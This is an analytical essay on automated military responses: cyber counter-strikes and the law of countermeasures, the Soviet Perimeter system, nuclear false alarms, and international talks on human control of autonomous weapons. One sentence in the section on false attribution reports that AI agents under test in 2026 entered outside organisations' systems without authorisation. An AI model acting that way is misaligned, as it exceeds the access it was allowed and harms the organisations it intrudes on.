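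An uncrewed boat that has lost its radio link is a harder case, because nobody can switch off its defences. The argument for letting it fire is also weaker, since no crew will die if a missile hits it. A navy could reasonably let such a boat intercept fast missiles far from civilian traffic. Near an airport or a shipping lane, the navy should not let it fire, even at the risk of losing the boat.

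## Automated responses to cyber attacks

An attack on a computer network can spread in seconds, which may be all the time a crew has to respond to a missile. In January 2003, Slammer, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the number would have grown about 130-fold while an operator spent one minute reading the alarm. This speed makes Slammer one of the strongest cases for an automatic response.

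The victim of a cyber attack knows less about who is responsible than the victim of shelling. Radar can trace a shell back to the gun that fired it, but hackers usually send their traffic through computers they have taken over in other countries, so at first the victim sees only the last computer in the chain.

### Blocking, disabling and striking back

A defender can block hostile traffic, disable the machine sending it, or strike other systems belonging to the state it suspects of the attack. Blocking resembles interception, while the other two are counter-strikes.

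The need for speed is mainly a reason to automate blocking. Companies have done this for decades, and the blocking happens on the defender's own equipment. A mistake cuts off an innocent user until someone lifts the block, which is usually easy to do.

Disabling the machine that is sending an attack helps only if the attack depends on that machine. If one server controls the attack, taking it offline may end the attack, at least until the hackers switch to another server. Disabling one machine would not have stopped the Slammer worm, because every infected machine spread the worm further.

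Striking the suspected state's other systems usually does not stop the attack traffic. It works, if at all, by persuading the government to call off its hackers, so there is as little reason to automate it as to automate a reprisal.

### False attribution

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

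Attackers also plant false evidence. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers soon found that one of these traces was forged, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Software that identifies attackers may also be biased towards those blamed most often in the past. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, warns that a system trained on past analyses might blame Iran too readily and miss attacks from China, Russia or criminal groups. A system that names the right state in 95% of tests may do much worse in use, because attackers can study the other 5% and imitate those cases.

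An intrusion need not be any state's decision, either: in 2026, AI agents under test entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

### Snowden's account of MonsterMind

The best-known claim about automatic counter-strikes in networks comes from Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. In an August 2014 interview with *Wired*, he described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said he learned of it during a briefing about an NSA data centre in Utah (The Moscow Times, 2014). According to him, the programme would constantly search traffic for patterns indicating a foreign attack and could hit back without human involvement.

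Snowden worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) adds that he feared the country hit by mistake might retaliate.

The US government has not confirmed Snowden's account, and "shooting back" could mean anything from briefly flooding a server with traffic to erasing its data. Even if MonsterMind never existed, any system that strikes whichever machine appears to be attacking could make the mistake he described.

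### The cap on countermeasures

*Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) notes that states and scholars widely accept that the law on the use of force applies to cyber activities in principle. But according to Deeks, an American legal scholar, most states have set a high threshold for what counts as an armed attack in networks, and many hostile acts fall below it. The victim of such an act has no right to respond with force in self-defence.

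It may still take countermeasures. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is justified because it responds to another state's breach and aims to end it. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54 of its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Compared with self-defence, they are strict:

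| | Countermeasure | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| What permits it | A state's breach of international law | An armed attack |
| Use of force | Never | Yes, if necessary |
| Permitted aim | To make the state stop and repair the harm | To stop the attack |
| Limit on size | Commensurate with the injury | On the prevailing view, what stopping the attack requires |
| Reversibility | Required as far as possible | Not required |

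Article 51 of the Commission's articles (unrelated to Article 51 of the UN Charter) explicitly limits the size of countermeasures, which must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The Commission explains that this limit applies even to measures that serve the permitted aim.

Suppose a foreign agency keeps a small bank's website offline for a day, and the only way to stop the agency is to shut down its country's whole payment system for a week. The cap forbids the shutdown even though nothing smaller would work, so a state that suffers a minor wrong may have to put up with it or rely on better defences, diplomacy and courts. Self-defence has no such separate limit under purpose-based proportionality.

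Fu Ying's demand that force be "commensurate" with the attack resembles the law of countermeasures more than the law of self-defence. But she was writing about force, which the law prohibits in countermeasures.

A machine could not calculate the cap as a simple ratio. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal considered France's refusal to let Pan Am switch to a smaller plane in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States had responded by moving to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American response was economically more severe, but the tribunal found it not "clearly disproportionate", because the dispute also raised a question of principle for American air agreements with many other countries. The tribunal said such judgments could only be approximate.

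In 1997, the ICJ also considered more than the amount of damage. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. The Court ruled the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river and had continuing effects on the area's ecology.

### Warnings and mistakes

Before taking countermeasures, the victim state must call on the responsible state to stop. It must also announce the countermeasures it plans to take and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets it skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind cases such as freezing bank assets before the other state can withdraw them. An automatic response to a fast cyber attack might fit this exception, but the victim would still have to call on the other state to stop. A program could send that call automatically,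 though it would mean little if the countermeasure followed a second later. Britain has said that it does not always have to give notice before responding to a covert intrusion.

A state that takes countermeasures must also be right that the other state broke the law, and the Commission says it "acts at its peril" if it is mistaken. It cannot excuse a wrongful strike by citing a high confidence score from its software. It also cannot direct countermeasures at criminals who act on their own, because countermeasures must respond to a breach by a state.

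States disagree about whether briefly disabling one computer abroad needs such a justification. The British attorney general accepted that states may not intervene in each other's internal affairs, but disputed that any rule forbids violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means (Schmitt 2020). On the British view, a brief shutdown that harms nobody might not break any rule, so the cap would not apply. France and the African Union maintain that cyber operations can violate sovereignty. A UN working group on cyber security finished its work in July 2025 without settling the matter. The British position would give Britain's automated defences more freedom, but would also allow other countries' systems to do the same to computers in Britain.

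### Traffic routed through a hospital

Suppose a state's hackers plant malware in the software that runs a foreign port's cranes. They control the malware through a computer that stores X-ray images at a hospital in a third country, where nobody knows about the intrusion. The malware stops the cranes for three hours, which costs the port $2 million.

The port's security system can block the hospital's address within a second. The hackers have to find another route, and the hospital probably notices nothing. If the port had regular business with the hospital, staff could restore the connection once they understood what had happened.

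Disabling the hospital's computer would add little protection for the port. It would stop the hackers from using that machine against anyone else, but doctors would lose access to their scans. If the hospital took ten urgent scans an hour and the computer stayed offline for six hours, sixty patients might have to wait or be treated without their scans.

The hospital's country has done nothing wrong, so the victim cannot take countermeasures against it. The Commission accepts that countermeasures may affect third countries indirectly, such as through lost trade, but the victim still acts unlawfully if it breaches its own obligations to a third country. If patients died, the shutdown might also count as a use of force. A state can sometimes plead necessity without proving who attacked it, but breaking the law must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.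 That plea would fail here because blocking was enough to protect that interest.

If the system struck other targets in whichever country the traffic came from, it would hit the hospital's country. If investigators instead proved which state employed the hackers, the cap might allow the victim to take the responsible agency's servers offline for several hours, but would hardly allow it to close that state's ports for a week.

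If the cranes had killed dockworkers and the cyber attack counted as an armed attack, the victim could use necessary force against the attacking state, but the hospital would be no easier to justify as a target. Margulies argues that even unintended spillover from lawful self-defence into a third country's networks would be an unlawful use of force. On that view, an automatic system must identify a computer's owner before disabling it, however serious the attack.

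### Margulies on speed and proportionality

Margulies nevertheless defends automatic responses. He argues that a strict reading of proportionality would reward whoever attacks first. The effects of a cyber operation are hard to predict, so a victim that must never exceed the original damage has to aim well below it. For example, if the effects can turn out 30% larger than planned, a state that suffered 100 units of damage has to aim for about 77. A response that weak may fail to persuade the attacker to stop.

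He would therefore give victims a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that international courts already allow governments in some other fields. If a state sabotages the control systems of one defence plant and this triggers the right of self-defence, the victim could disable several such plants or temporarily cut power to the attacker's military, but could not destroy the national power grid. To prepare for an all-out attack, he would let a state test its defences and milder options in advance, so that its software need not wait during the attack to see whether they work.

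In return, he expects states to take four precautions where feasible:

- map a rival's networks before any attack, by spying if necessary;
- check the software's conclusions with other systems that work differently;
- help repair damage to bystanders, for instance by supplying a software fix;
- have independent experts review how the system performed.

He acknowledges that some of this goes beyond existing law and that the duty to help with repairs is the hardest to put into practice.

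The argument for some leeway is convincing because nobody can match damage exactly. But if each side's software responds to one disabled plant by disabling several, the attacks will escalate, however accurately each system identifies its target.

The duty to spy creates another danger. In one of Margulies's examples, a state hides malware in a rival's government networks, where it watches for an attack and can strike back. If the rival finds the malware, it may well think the state is preparing a first strike. Margulies would have the state deploy a new version, if feasible, whenever the rival removed the old one.

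Using several systems helps only if they draw on different evidence. In the hospital case, programs that examine only the port's incoming traffic would all identify the same innocent computer. A software fix cannot undo the harm to a patient whose treatment came too late, and Margulies accepts that irreversible harm must still count in the assessment.

*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* is more sceptical, arguing that autonomous tools currently seem unable to establish whether an operation breaks international law, attribute it to a state, or limit their response to what is necessary and proportionate. Margulies's four precautions would reduce these problems, but none requires that a person be able to stop the software.

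### Undoing a response

People can sometimes undo a cyber response, a form of control they lack over a missile. If software wrongly takes a server offline, an operator who had no time to prevent this may still be able to restore the server within minutes. The legal preference for reversible countermeasures therefore also supports human intervention.

Whether a response is reversible depends on its method and its target. Flooding a server with traffic leaves its data intact, so the server usually works again once the flood stops. But Margulies points out that such a flood has no built-in time limit and can cause lasting losses, for instance to investors who cannot sell falling shares. Designers can add a timer that ends the flood after ten minutes unless a person renews it, though even ten minutes may be too long if the target is a hospital.

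When the attacker is known and there is time to plan, people can order the response themselves. During the 2018 congressional elections, American cyber forces temporarily cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social-media accounts. Margulies considers this proportionate because fair elections are so important.

Since May 2025, Japan has had a law that allows police and the armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. They normally need approval from an independent commission before acting, but in an emergency they may inform it afterwards instead. They must also consult the foreign minister about servers abroad. A hospital computer used in an attack could still be a target under such a law, but officials would have a chance to find out who owned it and ask the hospital to disconnect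 it.

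## Nuclear retaliation

Both proposed rules are hardest to apply to nuclear forces. Nuclear deterrence may depend on a threat to do far more damage than the enemy has done. Leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real, and they ordinarily cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch, whereas staff can often restore a server that software has wrongly taken offline.

### Large threats and short warnings

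A small nuclear power deters a large one by threatening losses greater than anything the large one could gain. A one-to-one cap on damage would rule out that threat as a response to a limited attack. A cap that also limited the type of weapon would forbid a nuclear reply to a conventional invasion, an option that the United States, Russia, Britain and France all refuse to rule out.

A cap on counter-attacks would restrain very little after an all-out nuclear attack. If the enemy has killed twenty million people, a one-to-one limit on deaths would permit killing twenty million in return, and only other rules, above all the ban on attacking civilians, would forbid it. A cap could do the most good after a limited nuclear strike, such as one on a single warship at sea, by keeping the first counter-attack away from cities.

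The second rule is hard to follow because there is so little time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Suppose officers need five minutes to detect and confirm it, five more to brief their leader, and ten to pass on the order and launch their own missiles from silos. That leaves the leader ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in twelve minutes, before any order could take effect.

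A state that launches on warning fires before the enemy's warheads land, relying only on sensor data. If the warning is false, no armed attack has occurred and the state has no right of self-defence. Roscini quotes the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1625 allowed war in defence of life only when the danger is "immediate and certain, not when it is merely assumed".

AI might help leaders use the ten minutes better. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and AI could improve how they process and verify the data. But AI might also leave the other side with less time. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر*, an Arabic account of a New York Times review of more than a hundred Chinese studies, reports fears that American AI could cut China's decision time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds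 or less. If American software could find China's missiles and help destroy them before launch, China might have to choose between launching on warning and losing its arsenal.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The American specialist Bruce Blair published the first details. Blair (1993) began with a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Later accounts describe roughly this sequence:

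1. Soviet leaders switch the system on. According to Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, they would do this when they detected possible incoming missiles, and it would release part of the secret launch codes.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground shock, light and air pressure.
3. If the sensors report an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and nothing more happens for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumes that commanders are alive and shuts down.
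4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.
5. The people in the bunker decide whether to fire the command missiles.
6. The command missiles fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which take off even if their own crews are dead.

Steps 3 to 5 are based on IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which says the person on duty might be a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* says the bunker has three duty officers and the system entered service in 1985.

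On this account, people had to act twice, once to switch Perimeter on and once to fire. The second decision gave little protection against a mistake because the duty officers had the authority to refuse but, with communication links down, could not ask anyone whether the sensors were right.

Sources disagree about whether the second decision existed. Blair wrote that Perimeter enabled thousands of warheads to be launched "automatically" if the top commanders were killed. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who had worked on it, insisted that people remained involved in its operation. In interviews after the Cold War, the missile designer Viktor Surikov said that engineers had designed a fully automatic version but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it. These accounts come from a few insiders, and several popular descriptions draw on the same 2009 article in *Wired*,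 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. None of the steps requires AI, and Russia has not disclosed whether it has added any.

### Whether an assured reply lets leaders wait

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a blog post quoting *Wired*, gives an argument for such a system. Yarynich and another Russian specialist, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said that the Soviets built Perimeter partly to restrain themselves. A leader who fears that the first warheads will destroy his ability to retaliate has a strong reason to launch on warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can switch Perimeter on and wait. If the alarm is false, no warheads land and the system shuts down.

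The argument is sound, though limited. It holds even though Moscow kept Perimeter secret, because a system that is too secret to deter the enemy can still calm the leaders who know about it.

However, the system can make mistakes. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, and the links have a one in 100 chance of failing. If the two faults are independent, both will occur in one crisis in 100,000. But a heavy conventional attack on the command posts could both shake the ground and cut the links, which would make the combination much more likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes related faults in Russian systems. The central command system sometimes entered a state in which it could not send orders, and in a few incidents individual silos or regiments reported that they were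 in "combat mode". The main system could still prevent an accidental launch, and Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening.

A state can also ensure retaliation is possible without letting a machine decide when to launch. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. Each submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may order the commander not to retaliate. Like Perimeter, this arrangement leaves the last step to someone with very little information, but the crew can spend days finding out what has happened. The case for letting leaders wait therefore supports forces that can survive an attack, and only a state without such forces needs a system like Perimeter to let its leaders wait.

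A further objection is that once deterrence has failed and the warheads have landed, retaliation may kill millions of people without saving any. Supporters answer that the threat deters only if the enemy believes it beforehand. That may be true, but it is a reason to make the threat. After an attack, a duty officer alone in a bunker would have to decide whether there was still any reason to carry it out.

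### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new satellites, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the alarm.

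It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, since his job was to assess and report warnings. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data. Others reply that Soviet leaders were unusually fearful that month, after their air force had shot down a Korean airliner, and might have believed a confident warning from Petrov's centre. The incident became public only in the 1990s, and much of the detail comes from Petrov's memory.

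### The submarine B-59

Roscini's example of human caution is the Soviet submarine B-59, where people aboard decided, with no machine involved, whether to fire. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges to make the submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and bad air.

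The best-known version comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. The political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer of equal rank to Savitsky, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced.

At least one captain from the same group of submarines doubted Orlov's story. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself described a danger after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and blinded the officers on the bridge with searchlights. A captain could have mistaken this for an attack and dived at once. Veterans remember the rules for firing the torpedo differently, though writers often say that three officers had to agree.

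### What such cases can support

Both stories suggest that a person may refuse to treat an ambiguous signal as the start of a war. They do not show how often people would refuse, and nobody can know what a different officer would have done in either case. If Orlov is right, a person also created the danger on B-59, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did when he mistook an airliner for a fighter.

A machine could also have applied part of Petrov's reasoning. Programmers could easily write a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, provided they thought of it in advance. It is harder to write software that discounts false sensor readings when the cause is something nobody foresaw, such as sunlight hitting clouds at an unusual angle.

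A training scenario in November 1979 and a faulty computer chip in June 1980 caused other false alarms, in which American command centres displayed Soviet attacks that were not happening. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. These incidents support a rule against launching on a warning from only one system. Because nobody can undo a nuclear strike, even a modest chance that a person will catch an error is a reason to leave the decision to a human, as long as the state can still retaliate later if the attack proves real.

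### Commitments to human control

Several governments have promised that people will control nuclear use, but the promises cover different things:

| Commitment | What people must control |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| France and the United Kingdom | All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions |
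| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

The United States joined Britain and France in the second formula in 2022. Its word "informing" covers the software that interprets warning data. The agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of 16 November 2024 omits that word, so a leader could comply with it while acting on an alarm that AI had produced and nobody had checked. Philip Reiner, the head of a Californian security institute, told Al Bayan that no state has given AI control of nuclear launches, but that AI systems now shape the information on which leaders would decide. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that this is happening before the safeguards are in place, and calls on every nuclear-armed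 state to review how its systems could fail.

Even the narrow Biden–Xi text took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser during the negotiations. China was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

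In 2023, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill to deny funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2024 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This statement is weaker than the bill because it does not withhold funding.

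On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the demand has only political weight.

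A state could vote against the resolution without supporting machines that launch missiles. France and Britain opposed it even though it takes note of their own pledge. The resolution goes further than a promise about the final decision, because it covers whole communications systems and asks governments to publish their doctrine. The United States also objected to international rules on AI more generally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes a U.S. complaint, made about a separate text on military AI, that such efforts could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

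### Russia and China in late 2026

The three largest nuclear powers came close to discussing the subject in November 2026. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), relaying a Hong Kong newspaper's unnamed sources, reported that they were seeking an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear field. The declaration that Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump issued in Shenzhen on 19 November does not mention AI. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirm that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin saying that nobody would be forced to comply.

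Trump and Xi discussed AI in a separate meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (WFTV, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

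Bessent's version covers more operations than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker requirement, since a person can be "involved" in a launch without controlling it. China has therefore made the United States a clear promise limited to nuclear use, and a broader but vaguer one on military AI. Russia has joined neither. India did not support resolution 80/23, but it told a UN meeting on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

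### Stopping a launch already ordered

The commitments concern the decision to launch, and none expressly requires that anyone be able to stop a launch once it has been ordered. A leader may be able to cancel the order in the few minutes before the crews carry it out. Bombers can turn back until they release their weapons. But operational ballistic missiles are not known to accept a command to abort or self-destruct in flight, although test missiles carry self-destruct charges. In Perimeter, an officer could refuse to fire the command missiles, but probably nobody could stop the nuclear missiles once they had received the codes and taken off.

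A rule that people must always be able to intervene would prohibit today's ballistic missiles if it covered their flight, because they cannot be recalled after launch. Few nuclear powers would accept that. If the rule applied only before launch, it would be weaker than the existing promises, because it would allow a system that fires unless someone objects. For nuclear weapons, requiring a person to approve the launch is more useful.

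In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting missiles with a device that could destroy them after an unauthorised or mistaken launch. It would have given officers up to half an hour to discover a false alarm. Critics of such devices fear that an enemy might steal or imitate the destruct code and disarm the whole force. Leaders might also launch more readily if they believed they could change their minds. An enemy who saw the missiles coming would not know that they might be destroyed in flight.

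### What the ICJ left open in 1996

A nuclear launch may be unlawful even if people decide on it. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ found that their use would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not conclude whether this would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on these findings, which were adopted by the president's casting vote. Three of the seven judges who voted against them did so because they considered nuclear weapons unlawful in every case.

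The Court did not explain what counts as a threat to a state's survival, or whether a state may use nuclear weapons to save an ally. It also left unclear whether a state in such danger could ignore the rules that protect civilians. The better reading is that it could not, since paragraph 42 of the opinion applies the law of armed conflict to self-defence as well. On that reading, the question remains open only for strikes that might satisfy both the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict, such as a strike on a fleet far from land.

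The Court also did not say how large a proportionate nuclear response could be. It declined to rule on reprisals, except to say that proportionality would limit any right to them, and it did not judge the policy of deterrence. It therefore set no cap on nuclear retaliation, but it also did not approve the threat to destroy more than the enemy has destroyed. A retaliatory strike launched by Perimeter would be hard to defend even under the possible exception for survival, because it could not save a state that had already ceased to exist. If part of the state had survived, the duty officers would need some reason to think that the enemy was about to fire again.

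## What governments have agreed and what they dispute

The ICJ set no limit on the size of a nuclear reply, and governments have not agreed on one for autonomous conventional weapons either. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, the group's task for 2024–2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The consensus rule lets any party block a text.

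### The December 2025 draft

By the end of 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters a person set beforehand and weapons used only to destroy objects, so an automatic gun that shoots down drones is covered.

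Under the draft, states should restrict the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Another clause would confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. These limits resemble the fixed budget that the patrol ship's officer might set, such as three missiles in two hours at launchers within 30 kilometres. But the draft contains no figures and does not refer to the attack that the weapon is responding to. An officer who allowed 24 missiles against every battery on the coast would also have set a limit, and she would have only the ordinary rules of war to judge whether it was too high.

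Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour. The draft thus gives equal standing to two options that the ICRC ranks, with deactivation as the default and self-destruction as the fallback.

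The draft's provisions on scale and deactivation are weaker than its prohibitions. It says states "should" adopt these measures, but it forbids them to use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

### The September 2026 argument over control

The draft final report of July 2026 kept four measures in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, lists them as a responsible chain of command, limits on operations, a ban on the system changing its own targets or mission without human involvement, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it, and urges states to keep them all.

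By then the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested new wording that left out the number of engagements. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore the phrase, and the ICRC said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done the same. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the idea, but argued that requiring new authorisation after a set number of engagements was a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions. Norway was right to want the phrase back, because a system limited only to certain targets, two hours and 30 kilometres could still fire every missile it carries.

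States disagreed more sharply about the ability to intervene. Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the system at that point.

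Norway's reading largely answers Singapore's objection. An officer who has no time to judge one incoming missile may still be able to switch the system off after its first mistaken shot. But "throughout" suggests the stricter reading, so Singapore had reason to ask for other wording.

The chair's version said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. Pakistan warned that this determination could replace control. A commander might carefully assess the weapon before activating it and then have no means of restraining it. If an officer on the patrol ship made a sound judgment at dawn but could not stop the system at noon, she would satisfy the chair's wording but not Ireland's test.

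Israel thought even the chair's version demanded too much. It said that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. It wanted the text to say that control measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Canada also denied that the measures were cumulative obligations.

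The ICRC took the opposite view and called the measures a minimum. The measures set no maximum area or duration, and some only required that a user "can" do certain things. Yet the ICRC also said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Under this approach, a state might more easily justify a short automatic interception far from civilians than a long search for launchers near a village.

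### What the final report kept and dropped

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the early hours of the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated one day earlier, 3 September. The following week, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in November.

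According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker wording. The final report no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgment.

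Other participants' accounts partly show what happened to paragraph 36. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and includes "relevant measures". Italy confirmed that control may be direct or indirect. France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the missing elements, and Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. These accounts do not establish whether the clause on deactivation was kept or the number of engagements was restored, so they do not justify citing the report as proof that governments have agreed on an off switch.

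A few hours before the report's adoption, Türkiye said that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a human had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to a United Nations transcript. It added that references to control and judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct human control. On this reading, the patrol ship's system could shoot down drones by itself once the officer had set its limits. Türkiye did not say whether self-protection also covers a strike on the launcher.

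This was one state's interpretation of an unfinished text, and the chair agreed only to put it on record. Paragraph 36D may also have changed afterwards, since Türkiye's wording suggests that it dealt with mission parameters, a subject France found missing a week later.

The report contains no general exemption for defensive systems. In the same transcript, the chair recorded that its description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. The description therefore covers a ship's gun that can choose among incoming missiles, even though the gun was built for defence.

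One commentator, writing for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, concluded that the report does little more than restate existing IHL. That is a fair assessment of its legal effect, since the report is not binding. But its shared description of the weapons is useful, because states had failed for years to agree on what they were negotiating about.

### A two-year mandate

The CCW's parties met from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a Review Conference, held every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating binding rules. Campaigners wanted the parties to allow one year for the negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

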